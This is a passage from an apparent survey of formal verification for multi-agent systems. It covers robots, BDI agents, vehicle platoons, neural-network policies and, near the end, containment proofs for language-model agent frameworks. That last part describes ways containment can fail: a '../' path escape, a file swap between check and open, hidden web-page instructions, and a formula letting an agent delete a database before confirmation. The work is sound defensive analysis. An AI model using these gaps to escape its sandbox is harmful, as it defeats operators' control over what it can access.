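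The theorem doesn't extend to agents that see the whole state, because such agents could react to the intermediate states that the reduction leaves out. A limited view makes strategies harder to find, but it also makes this reduction possible.

### Proofs for any number of agents

A proof for a system of thirty robots doesn't cover the same system with thirty-one. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) checks safety for every number of agents at once, provided the kinds of agent are fixed in advance.

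In the main example, an unknown number of robots attack a position defended by a cannon. Each robot must pass through waypoint A or B to reach the target. The cannon can block one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at robots that have reached either one. Snow may cover some of the paths, and the proof has to hold wherever the snow lies.

The formula "there is a robot j at the target" describes the bad states for any number of robots. The program searches backwards from it, repeatedly adding the states that can lead to a bad state in one more step:

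Pre(φ) = ∃s′ [T(s, s′) ∧ φ(s′)].

The actions are part of the state here, so the formula doesn't list them separately. The system is unsafe if the search reaches an initial state, and safe if the search stops finding new states first. The variables form arrays with one cell per robot. A SAT solver can't handle arrays directly, so the program uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which also accepts formulas about objects other than yes-or-no variables.

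Felli and colleagues define two kinds of joint step. In a concurrent step, every agent that can take part in a shared action must do so, while in an interleaved step some may stay out. Being hit by the cannon is a shared action, so a blast destroys every robot at the waypoint in the concurrent model but may destroy only one in the interleaved model. This difference can decide whether the system is safe. If the cannon keeps the pulse on A and fires whenever robots arrive at B, the target is safe in the concurrent model. In the interleaved model, two robots can go to B together, and one that survives the blast can reach the target.

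The strength of the result also depends on the kind of step:

| | Interleaved steps | Concurrent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Is "safe" always correct? | yes | yes |
| Is "unsafe" always correct? | yes | no, it may be a false alarm |
| Does the search find every unsafe system? | yes | yes |
| Does the search always end? | yes, under a condition on the formulas | no general guarantee |

False alarms occur because "every robot that can take part does" is a statement about all robots, and the available method can fail to account for some of them. The condition in the last row is that formulas don't compare the variables of different agents. For example, a formula may include "robot 1 is at A and robot 2 is at A", but not "robot 1 and robot 2 are in the same place".

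On a laptop from 2015, the program took 2.7 seconds to find that the attackers can win if the cannon follows no particular plan. It took 6.7 seconds to prove that two trains are never in a tunnel at the same time, for any number of ordinary and priority trains. With four kinds of ordinary train, it took 58 seconds. The cannon example needed over 800,000 calls to the solver with three kinds of attacker, and 4 million with four. The amount of computation therefore rises sharply with each additional kind of agent, but doesn't depend on how many agents there are.

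These measurements are for interleaved steps, the only ones the tool supported at the time. The method checks only whether a bad state is reachable, not whether any agent has a strategy to avoid it.

### Counting agents instead of naming them

De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, study strategies for identical agents. In their models, the next state depends only on how many agents take each action. For ten robots with five actions each, this reduces nearly ten million joint actions to 1,001 ways of dividing the robots among the actions.

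The modeller writes the conditions for each transition in Presburger arithmetic, which has whole numbers, addition and comparison but no multiplication of variables. An algorithm can decide whether any statement in this language is true. Let kᵢ be the number of controllable agents that take action i, and ℓᵢ the number of uncontrollable agents that do. Counting idling as an action, C controllable agents can force the next state into a set Q against N uncontrollable ones if

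∃k₁ … ∃kₙ [k₁ + … + kₙ = C ∧ ∀ℓ₁ … ∀ℓₙ (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ = N → g(k₁ + ℓ₁, …, kₙ + ℓₙ))].

Here g is the condition for moving to a state in Q, and the quantifiers range only over actions available in the current state. This is Force with numbers in place of joint actions. The designer can also leave C and N unspecified and ask, for example, whether some number of controllable agents is enough against any number of opponents.

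De Masellis and Goranko use the example of a fortress with three entry points, which falls only if the enemy takes all three at once. Neither commander can see how the other has divided their own soldiers among the entry points. An entry point falls if it has fewer than a minimum number of defenders or if the attackers there outnumber them, but a full garrison holds it against any number of attackers.

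Suppose the minimum is 2 and a full garrison is 10 at each of the three entry points. If nine defenders stand three at each, the enemy needs four at each, or twelve in all. The fortress is then safe against eleven attackers, but no arrangement of nine defenders is safe against twelve. With a tenth defender, the commander can put all ten at one entry point and hold the fortress against an army of any size.

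The number of variables in the formula depends on the number of actions, not the number of agents. But agents in these models have no positions or memories of their own, and all of them have the same actions available at any moment. These models therefore suit votes, markets and server loads better than the doorway, where a jammed robot has fewer actions available than the others.

### Checking one agent at a time

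When agents differ, an engineer may still be able to check them separately. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer replaces everything around an agent with a simpler abstraction that allows at least as much behaviour. If the agent has a strategy that works against the abstraction, the same strategy works in the full system. If it has none, the check is inconclusive, because the abstraction may allow behaviour that never occurs in the full system.

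Mikulski and colleagues propose a rule that requires two checks for each agent in a coalition. The agent must be able to ensure its own goal against the abstraction, and the abstraction must cover everything the agent's real neighbours can do. If every agent passes both checks, the coalition can ensure all its members' goals together. Guarantees didn't always combine this way in the doorway example, because one robot's crossing could remove the other's option to cross. Here, no agent can make another's action unavailable, because each agent changes only its own variables and must have a possible transition whatever values the others' variables take.

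In the election example, the question is whether the first voter can ensure that she is never punished unless she voted for candidate 1. In the abstraction, a simplified coercer waits for her report and may treat the other voters in any way. The times below are for an approximate method, which gave a conclusive answer in every case it finished.

| Voters | States, whole model | Time | States, with abstraction | Time |
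|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | under 0.1 s | 161 | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 12,200 | 0.8 s | 1,127 | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | 279,000 | 30 s | 7,889 | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 6.43 million | over 2 hours | 55,200 | 8 s |
| 6 | not finished | over 2 hours | 386,000 | 135 s |
| 7 | not finished | over 2 hours | not finished | over 2 hours |

A simple depth-first search for a strategy finished for up to four voters on the whole model and up to six with the abstraction, taking less than 0.1 seconds in each case. Each extra voter multiplies the number of states by about 7 with the abstraction, instead of 23, so the growth is still exponential.

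A better abstraction can keep the search from growing with the number of robots. In the doorway with the latch, r1 crosses only when the door is open and the latch is on. We can replace the person and all the other robots with an abstraction that may do anything except close a latched door. A search of r1's few situations then shows that r1 is never jammed. Since no one can close a latched door in the real doorway either, this result holds for any number of robots. The same proof applies to every robot that follows r1's policy.

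It does not prove that the robots will arrive, though, because robots that start together and follow the same policy will still bump into each other forever. To get them through, the designer has to decide which robot goes first and check that rule on a model with more than one robot.

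## Verifying the decision programs of robots and vehicles

So far, r1's policy has been a rule in a model. On a real robot it is part of a program, and if the program contains a mistake, the properties the designer proved about the rule may not hold for the robot.

A robot runs too much software for a model checker to cover, and some of it, such as motor control, deals with continuous quantities. But many robots have a separate component for high-level decisions, such as where to go next and when to stop. Fisher and colleagues point out in *Verifying autonomous systems* that this component rarely uses exact sensor readings. Other software turns the readings into simple facts such as "the door is open", which leaves a limited number of situations to check.

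### Beliefs, goals and plans

Engineers often program the decision-maker as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are the information it has stored, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer writes plans, which determine what the agent does given its goals and beliefs.

In Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, r1's plan for setting the latch could look like this:

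`+!in_right : {B open, ~B latch_on} <- set_latch`

If r1 has the goal of being in the right room, believes that the door is open and doesn't believe that the latch is on, it sets the latch. It keeps trying the plans for this goal until it believes it is in the right room. A first version of the program might have three plans:

| r1 believes | r1 does |
|---|---|
| the door is open and the latch is off | set the latch |
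| the latch is on | cross |
| the door is closed | wait |

Most model checkers would need a hand-made model of this program. But Gwendolen runs on Java, and Java PathFinder, a modified version of the virtual machine that runs Java programs, can search such programs directly. Wherever the program could continue in several ways, Java PathFinder saves the current state, follows one continuation and later returns to try the others. An extension, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), can also inspect an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions, so engineers can write properties about them.

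### Percepts in any combination

The facts that reach an agent from outside are its percepts. A checker needs something to supply them, and a detailed simulation would contain many hidden assumptions about the world. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid this with a method in five steps:

1. Separate the decision-maker from the rest of the system and list its possible inputs and outputs.
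2. Check its program while percepts and messages arrive in any combination.
3. Add assumptions or separately proved results about the physical system, and derive further properties from them.
4. If the program changes, repeat the check. If only the knowledge of the environment changes, revise the assumptions.
5. For several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by logical deduction.

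In the second step, a small Java program draws a new set of percepts at random each time the agent acts. The checker branches at each draw to explore every possible set. Two yes-or-no percepts give four sets per action, and ten give 1,024. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time, so percepts change only when the agent acts.

This check would find a fault in r1's program. In the building, the latch can't be on while the door is closed, but a faulty sensor could report both. Two plans then apply, and if r1 selects the second, it drives into the closed door. Dennis's later overview, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, says the method typically finds errors like this, where the programmer has not decided what the agent should do when several things happen at once. The programmer can fix r1's program by adding "the door is open" to the conditions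 for crossing.

### What the agent believes and what happens

Because the environment in this check has no physical state, the safety property has to be about beliefs. Dennis and colleagues check G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes", instead of G ¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens"). They paraphrase their formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula is stricter, because an agent with no belief either way satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula.

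The difference matters because an agent that knows very little can be in danger without believing that it is. For example, the reckless r1 ignores the latch and crosses whenever it believes the door is open. It passes a check that it never drives at a door it believes to be closed, but the person can still close the door on it.

Fisher and colleagues defend the weaker property by comparing agents with people. We consider a driver safe if they choose the safest option they can see, given what they know. The property also distinguishes a robot that causes harm unknowingly from one that knew of the danger and went ahead. When arguing that an aircraft is safe, engineers usually just assume that the pilot means well, but they can examine an agent's choices.

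They tried this on an agent for an unmanned aircraft, using three of the British Rules of the Air. The first requires an aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision. The second requires all turns near an aerodrome to be to the left unless the pilot has other instructions. The third forbids taxiing without clearance. AJPF verified a formula for each, such as "if the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance". Writing rules as formulas can also reveal conflicts between them. The first two conflict when another aircraft approaches head-on during a turn near an aerodrome, unless avoiding a collision doesn't count as a turn under the second rule.

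To get from beliefs to facts, the engineer needs the third step of the method. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid of rubble for a trapped person. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions:

- the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square;
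- it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there;
- the person doesn't move.

An automatic theorem prover then derived the result. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person and the robot could keep missing each other.

A second robot, which lifts rubble, illustrates the fifth step. The searcher sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and the lifter frees the person if it receives such a message. If messages arrive, then whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. The checker does not have to search the two programs together. But the lifter stores the belief "free" once it has carried out its plan, so this result does not show that the person is actually free.

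### Satellites and a cruise control

The largest example in the paper on practical verification is a program for satellites that fly in formation. Its programmers had not written it with verification in mind, and had tested it in simulation and on satellite hardware in a laboratory. AJPF still found gaps, such as missing plans for a thruster that broke after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or for one that broke again after a repair. The team added plans for these cases.

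| Program and percepts | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| one satellite, no thruster can break | 33 | 10 seconds |
| one satellite, any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| one satellite, only one thruster can break, with assumptions about repairs | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| leader of four satellites, one formation | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| leader of four satellites, changing formation | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

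These are small numbers of states for a model checker, but each state took between about 0.15 and 1.2 seconds because AJPF has to run the agent's program to find the next state. The property in the third row is that the satellite eventually believes it is keeping its position, provided that repairs work. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove this for the case where all three thrusters could break, but the formula with the necessary assumptions was too large to process in a reasonable time.

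A car's cruise control has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Other researchers had already used a theorem prover for continuous motion to prove that cars don't collide if they accelerate only when the distance is safe according to a certain equation. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and responds to the driver's pedals. They proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If the rest of the car evaluates the equation correctly and reports the result to the agent in time, the two proofs together imply that cars controlled this way don't collide.

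The cruise control has four percepts: safe to accelerate, at the speed limit, driver braking and driver accelerating. Dennis's overview compares an unrestricted check, which includes drivers who press both pedals at once, with one that assumes drivers never do this and accelerate only when it is safe. Pressing both pedals may be unrealistic, but a broken sensor could report it. If the two assumptions apply to each set of percepts separately, they leave 10 of the 16 sets.

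| Percepts | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| any combination | 4,906 | 32 minutes 17 seconds |
| only those the assumptions allow | 1,677 | 8 minutes 22 seconds |

The researchers then removed the part of the program that overrides a driver who accelerates dangerously. The unrestricted check found the resulting error. The restricted check still passed the program, because its assumptions excluded such drivers. In a motorway simulation, a monitor generated from the same assumptions raised a warning when the driver broke them. Such a monitor makes a restricted check less risky, but the designer still has to decide what the car does after the warning.

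### A platoon of vehicles

In a platoon, vehicles automatically follow a lead vehicle driven by a person. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) checks the programs that let vehicles join and leave. To join in front of vehicle X, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells X to open a gap of about 17 metres, and agrees to the request once X has done so. The joining vehicle's driver then changes lane by hand, and automatic speed control takes over. Automatic steering starts when the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away, and X then closes the gap to about 5 metres.

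AJPF can check whether the joining vehicle waits for the agreement, but it can't handle time limits and is too slow for a whole platoon. Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the work between two tools:

| | AJPF | Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems |
|---|---|---|
| What it searches | the real program of one vehicle | a hand-made model of a leader and three vehicles |
| What it leaves out | time, and the details of the other vehicles | beliefs, goals and plans |
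| Example of a result | a vehicle that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane | when a vehicle has the agreement, there is a gap for it |
| Time taken | about 12 hours | under 3 seconds |

Uppaal also showed that a vehicle that completes the joining procedure takes between 50 and 90 seconds, given engineers' estimates for each manoeuvre.

Kamali and colleagues prove that both sets of results hold for the complete system. The AJPF results carry over because the untimed surroundings in that check allow everything the real surroundings can do, and more. The Uppaal results carry over if the simplified agents have the same timing as the real ones. The proof assumes that the agents' own computation takes no significant time and that no property mixes time and belief, as "within five seconds, the vehicle believes it has permission" does.

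The AJPF result in the table rules out changing lane before the agreement arrives, even though a run in which the vehicle changes lane first and gets the agreement later would satisfy the formula. In an unrestricted environment, the agreement may never arrive. If the program ever changed lane too early, the search would therefore include a run in which it did so and never received the agreement, and that run would be a counterexample. Kamali and colleagues also give a stronger formula that explicitly forbids changing lane before the agreement arrives.

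Together, the two results in the table suggest that no vehicle changes lane before there is a gap, assuming that a vehicle believes it has the leader's agreement only if the leader sent it. A corrupted message could violate this assumption, and the two proofs could then not be combined.

Kamali and colleagues built the timed model by hand, which is another weak point. To test whether it matches the program, they described the model's behaviour in temporal formulas and used AJPF to check these on the program. They hoped to generate the model automatically in future. The model also lets the leader handle only one request at a time, so it does not cover two vehicles asking to join at once.

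The verified program was the one that drove the simulated vehicles, but without two procedures for handling delayed messages. One keeps the platoon safe during a temporary delay, and the other dissolves it if the delay is permanent. With these procedures added, AJPF could not verify any property. The proofs therefore don't cover message delays, when the program's decisions would matter a great deal.

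Dennis's overview describes a more general way of combining results, for a rescue rover with two BDI agents and a route planner. Each component has a contract stating what it assumes and guarantees, and the engineer derives properties of the whole rover from these contracts. An agent's contract covers all positions on the map, but AJPF can check it only for particular positions.

### An environment that changes between steps

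Random percepts do not depend on earlier percepts or actions, so a storm can vanish and return between two actions, and an object the agent has just picked up can still appear on the ground. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues give the environment its own state, which contains facts, such as "the weather is harsh", and new tasks for the agent. For each state, the modeller lists the states that outside events could produce next.

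The agent and the environment then take turns in a fixed cycle:

1. The environment moves to one of its possible next states.
2. The agent replaces its beliefs with the facts in the new state and notes any new tasks.
3. The agent takes one small step, such as accepting a task, choosing a plan or carrying out an action.

In many descriptions of BDI agents, an agent believes that its action has worked as soon as it acts. Here, the action changes only the environment, and the agent learns the result when it next observes the environment. The environment takes another step before then, so another agent or a person may already have undone the action.

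The framework represents both sides as bigraphs, a notation by Robin Milner. In a bigraph, a state is a graph of nested and linked objects, and rules replace one part of the graph with another. A program applies the rules until it has found all reachable states, and a model checker searches the result. The agent's plans are written in CAN, a language for defining BDI agents precisely. If a robot runs other software, it would have to be shown separately that its program behaves the same way as the CAN plans.

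Archibald and colleagues tested the framework on a drone that patrols until it detects an object, then returns to base. In harsh weather it should park and wait. The checker found two ways the drone could fly home through bad weather. It might detect an object while it was still parking, which completed the patrol goal and made it leave early. Or the weather might worsen just after the detection, when the plan for returning no longer took the weather into account. They corrected both errors, and the new design met the requirement. The original design had 167 states and took 54 seconds to build, and the corrected one had 282 and took 129 seconds.

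Neither design guarantees that the drone finishes its mission. There may never be an object to detect, or the weather may turn harsh every time the drone is about to fly. The designer would need a fairness assumption to exclude such runs, as in the example of the person who keeps closing the door.

Archibald and colleagues say their method covers all agent behaviours in all possible environments, while earlier methods cover only some environments. "All possible environments" means every sequence of changes that the modeller has listed. In the drone example, an object never disappears once it is there, and harsh weather clears only after the drone has waited. The agent also sees the whole environment correctly. Dennis and colleagues' random percepts are less restricted in both respects. The bigraph framework adds the possibility that the world changes in the middle of a decision, between choosing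 a plan and carrying it out.

CAN-verify, a later tool by Xu and colleagues, can repeat the check for different initial beliefs and accepts requirements in natural language. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) covers agents with noisy sensors and actions that sometimes fail.

### How each method treats simultaneous actions

The three methods in this section handle simultaneous actions differently:

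| | Random percepts | Timed model of the platoon | Bigraph framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the environment does | supplies new percepts | moves vehicles and exchanges messages | changes a shared state |
| When it does so | each time the agent acts | at any moment within stated time limits | before each small step of the agent |
| Effect of an agent's action | none in the model, since any percepts may follow | starts a manoeuvre that takes time | changes the state at once |

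The reckless r1 shows why this matters. With random percepts, the model contains no door that could close on r1. A jam could appear only as another percept, "jammed", with no connection to r1's decision to cross.

In the bigraph framework, r1 crosses in a single step between two moves by the person. A checker would therefore prove that the reckless r1 is never jammed, unless the modeller splits the crossing in two, as in other models where agents act one at a time. The drone's flight home also takes one step, so a storm can't start on the way unless the modeller splits the flight too.

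A timed model suits the doorway best. If crossing takes four seconds, the person can close the door after two, and the modeller can specify that this causes a jam. The result then depends on how accurate the durations are.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety system for nuclear site inspections and used it on a real robot. They left the robot's navigation software unverified and added a Gwendolen agent that can overrule it. The agent's only plan is to stop when an obstacle is less than 5 centimetres away. A small program passes the navigation software's commands to the wheels unless the agent has requested a stop, in which case it sends a speed of zero. They proved this rule in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, using a model of the program rather than its Python code.

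In simulation, the agent stopped the robot often and continued to do so after the team adjusted the route planner to avoid unsafe areas. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time.

The formal result about the agent is weaker than these tests suggest. The requirement is to stop immediately, but AJPF can't express deadlines, so the proof shows only that an agent that believes it is too close *eventually* believes it has stopped. The plan adds the belief "stopped" after sending the command, whether or not the wheels have stopped turning. The published extract of the test environment also supplies the percept "stopped" at random but never "too close". Unless the full code supplies "too close" elsewhere, the agent never has the belief that triggers the plan, and the proof is vacuous.

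Benjumea and colleagues also acknowledge that the safety agent shares its computer and laser scanner with the software it supervises, so one fault could disable both. They add that stopping is not always safe, for instance beside a hazardous object.

BDI languages have few users, and many roboticists prefer behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's tasks and conditions in a tree. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that translates these trees into formal models. Engineers can check a model and then run it on the robot, which avoids the gap between model and program in a different way from AJPF. *BehaVerify* (2026) is another tool for verifying behaviour trees.

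The size of the search remains a problem. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) argues that model checking several agents can be as impractical as testing them thoroughly. It suggests proof assistants such as Lean, in which a person builds a proof and a computer checks each step. Some checks can also be left until the robot is running. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso take programs that block an agent's unsafe actions and extend them to respond to what other agents do.

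A proof about a program also no longer applies once somebody changes the program. At the 2026 EMAS workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, Abeywickrama, Fisher, Wheeler and Dennis proposed a framework that links the evidence from design, operation and later updates, so that engineers can keep a safety argument up to date. They have put only the design stage into practice so far.

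## Verifying agents driven by neural networks and language models

When a check of a BDI agent fails, the engineer can look for the faulty plan and correct it. A neural network has no plans to inspect, since it computes each action from thousands or billions of parameters set in training, and usually nobody can tell which of them make a robot cross at the wrong moment. A checker can still treat the network as a policy, because it maps what the agent observes to an action.

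### A network as a set of constraints

Each unit in a typical network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If x always lies between −M and M, then y = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ) and y ≤ Mδ

for some δ that is either 0 or 1. With δ = 1, the inequalities force y to equal x, and with δ = 0 they force y to be 0. The whole network becomes a list of linear inequalities with one yes-or-no variable per unit.

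A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver can search for numbers that satisfy such a list. Suppose r1's network receives the width of the door's opening. To check whether the network ever outputs "cross" when the opening is too narrow, the engineer adds "the opening is too narrow" and "the output is cross" to the list. If the solver finds no solution, the network never does this for any of the infinitely many possible readings.

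This covers a single decision, whereas *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that act repeatedly. Each agent is a feed-forward ReLU network, so its action depends only on its current observation. The environment is nondeterministic. Such a model gives the set of possible next states, so it doesn't need to name the environment's own actions. A modeller who starts with named environment actions gets the same set by taking every state that some environment action can lead to, as in the relation R for a fixed policy.

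Akintunde and colleagues prove that reachability is undecidable for these systems, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every network and environment, whether some run reaches a given kind of state. The states here contain real numbers, whereas the doorway has only finitely many states. A single real number can store unlimited data in its digits, and rules built from linear pieces can read and change those digits, so a small system of this kind can imitate any computer program.

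They therefore define a bounded version of CTL, whose formulas describe only a limited number of steps. Checking these formulas is decidable but PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is in coNEXPTIME, so when a property fails, there is evidence of the failure that a program can check in exponential time. The bounded formulas are useful for finding errors that appear within a few steps. Akintunde and colleagues tried their MILP method on a variant of VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, and on a frozen lake where an agent must avoid holes in the ice.

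### Agents with memory

A feed-forward network can't remember that the door closed a moment ago. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, add memory and allow several agents. If xₜ is the state of the environment at time t and aᵢ is agent i's action, then

xₜ ∈ τ(xₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₛ),

where all s actions belong to the previous step and τ returns the set of possible next states. As in a concurrent game structure, all agents act at once, and τ has to cover every joint action. Each agent receives its own observation of the state and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next.

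The requirements are formulas of linear temporal logic whose basic statements are linear inequalities, such as "the robot's speed is at most 2". Verification is decidable if the formula covers a fixed number of steps, but undecidable in general if it contains an unbounded "always" or "eventually".

For a fixed number of steps, the program first tries a fast approximate method. It keeps a lowest and a highest value for every number in the system and pushes these bounds through the network one step at a time. Hosseini and colleagues give a small example with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1:

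- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which lies between 0 and 1;
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which lies between 0 and 2;
- the new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + the old z), starting from z = 0.

From the bounds alone, y₁ − y₂ could be as high as 1 in every step, so z is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. This proves that z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three. In fact z stays at 0, because y₁ − y₂ equals −2x₁ if x₂ is the larger input and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise, and so is never positive. The bounds are looser than this because they allow y₁ and y₂ to vary independently.

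An exact MILP search does find it, but each additional step adds another copy of the network's yes-or-no variables. The fast method also helps here by removing some of these variables. Since x₁ + x₂ can't be negative, y₂ equals x₁ + x₂, and the solver needs no yes-or-no variable for that unit.

Hosseini and colleagues combine three methods to handle runs of unlimited length. Two of them, bounded search and lasso search, also work for finite models. Lasso search looks for a run that enters a loop without reaching the goal, and here the loop must also return the agents' hidden states to their earlier values. The third method uses an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step leaves. If every state in the invariant is good, no run can reach a bad state. The program searches for an invariant by growing the set of starting states until no step adds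 anything, or by shrinking the set of all conceivable states.

| Method | Can prove "always p" | Can refute "always p" | Can prove "eventually p" | Can refute "eventually p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bounded search | no | yes | yes | no |
| lasso search | no | no | no | yes |
| invariants | yes | no | no | yes |

Together the methods cover every column, and the program applies them to the parts of longer formulas. "Can" means only that a method sometimes succeeds. The problem is undecidable, so any such program must fail to give an answer in some cases.

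The lasso algorithm, at least as printed, has an error. It reports a loop if the same state can occur after two different numbers of steps, even if the two occurrences belong to different runs. Suppose a system starts in A or B, A leads to B, and B leads to the goal. B can occur at the start or after one step, so the algorithm reports a loop, although every run reaches the goal within two steps. The algorithm should require a single run to visit the state twice, as the paper's definition of a lasso does.

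### How far the benchmarks go

Hosseini and colleagues tested small recurrent networks on standard control tasks, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check. In one task, a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The program proved within 12 seconds that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever. A network with a single layer of 16 units failed every version of the requirement, and one with 32 units was much harder to check. In another task, a pendulum must eventually swing upright. Three of the four checks on a network with two recurrent layers of 10 units ran out of time.

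The lunar lander task has a nondeterministic wind. The table gives the time needed to check that the lander tilts by less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps, for a network with two layers of 32 units.

| Steps ahead | RNSVerify, an older tool | Earlier method by Hosseini and Lomuscio | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

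The paper describes the new method as about ten times as fast as the best earlier one. That is true of some of the shortest checks, but from the fourth step on, the method is only 1.3 to 4 times as fast, according to the published times. Ten steps also cover only a small part of a landing.

The last benchmark has two or four agents, which move at the same time and should cover all the landmarks without colliding. Each formula nests two time limits of up to nine steps, so a check can look up to 18 steps ahead, and checking time grows almost exponentially with the limit. Both formulas concern only the first agent. One requires it to reach a landmark and stay at one for a while, and the other requires it to keep coming back to one. According to the printed results, the agent always meets the first requirement but not always the second. This is impossible with the time limits used, because meeting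 the first implies meeting the second. The two formulas were probably swapped, since the text describes them in the opposite order. Neither formula covers collisions, so the checks don't establish that the agents avoid each other.

The motion in all these tasks involves trigonometric functions. The method replaces them with piecewise-linear approximations, and the proofs apply to those approximations.

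### Language models are too large for this

A language model is also a neural network, but it has billions of weights and outputs text of varying length. According to *BEAVER* (2025), researchers generally consider it infeasible to verify everything such a model might write.

Papers on verified language-model agents take one of three approaches. Some treat the language model as a component that may output anything and prove properties of the program around it. Some query a fixed language model for its action in each state and check the resulting policy. Others have a language model write a plan or a formal model, which a checker then examines. All three are called verification of language-model agents, but only the second checks the decisions of a particular language model.

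### A component that may output anything

A language-model agent usually consists of a model and an ordinary program, called its framework. The model writes text, and the framework extracts an action from that text, such as opening a file, and carries it out. In the workshop paper *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify a minimal framework, PocketFlow. They use Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier that the nuclear inspection team used.

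The language model is declared in Dafny as a method without any code. The declaration gives only the type of the method's result, so the proof must hold for every action of that type. The designer chose the model and may have trained it carefully, but in the proof its actions are uncontrollable, like those of the person at the door.

The framework offers four types of action. Its policy has three rules:

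- the agent reads files only in its workspace folder;
- it calls only tools on an approved list;
- it stops after a set number of steps.

Moon and Varshney start with an abstract state machine that satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions. They then prove that each step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step of the abstract machine with the same action. By induction, every run of the detailed model matches a run of the abstract machine and so satisfies the policy. If the framework rejects an action, the rejection counts as a step with no outside effect.

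Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework. A larger language model wouldn't make the proof longer, because the proof doesn't depend on the model's internals. Moon and Varshney also used language models to write the specifications and proofs, in four runs on two workflows. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (pieces of text).

One run produced a vacuous proof. The workflow added documents to a reading list, but the specification template had a field only for tool calls. When the language model writing the specification was given the program, it detected the mismatch and left the tool-call field empty. The property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded calls, and the proof did not restrict which documents the agent could read. The result passed all three automatic quality checks, including one meant to catch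 vacuous specifications.

The rule about files could also be too weak. The published extract tests whether a file's path begins with the name of the workspace. The path `/workspace/../private` passes this test, although `..` leads back out of the folder. Unless another part of the program resolves such paths first, the agent could obey the proved rule and still read private files.

This model doesn't represent users and tools as separate agents. These rules don't require it to, because a user's message or a tool's reply can affect only which action the language model picks next, and the proof covers every action it could pick. The proof therefore holds even if the language model follows instructions hidden in a web page.

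The framework handles one action at a time, and Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover concurrent actions by other programs. For example, another agent might replace a permitted file with a link to a private one after the framework checks the path but before it opens the file. This is the same kind of interference as a person closing the door on a crossing robot, and the model has no step in which it can happen. The proof also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework.

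*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise treats the language model as an adversary that may do anything. In its expected use, engineers write formal proofs only for the few skills that can do serious damage, such as making payments. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents, with an interpreter verified in the proof assistant Lean. Its main theorem proves limits on how information can flow in every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code.

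*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint, also describes the language model as a component that may choose anything, inside a finite state machine. Its experiments check only recorded runs from 15 invented scenarios, not all the runs of that machine, so they are tests against temporal formulas rather than a proof. Of the 15 verdicts, 13 (86.67%) were correct. One of the formulas, as written, requires a human to confirm a critical action within a certain number of steps after it happens, so an agent could delete a database before anyone confirms the deletion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, places *AgentVerify* in the group with a high risk of bias.

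### Asking a model what it would do in every state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, check the decisions of particular models. The engineer supplies a model of the task in which every action has a stated probability of leading to each next state. The program then builds the part of it that the language model can reach:

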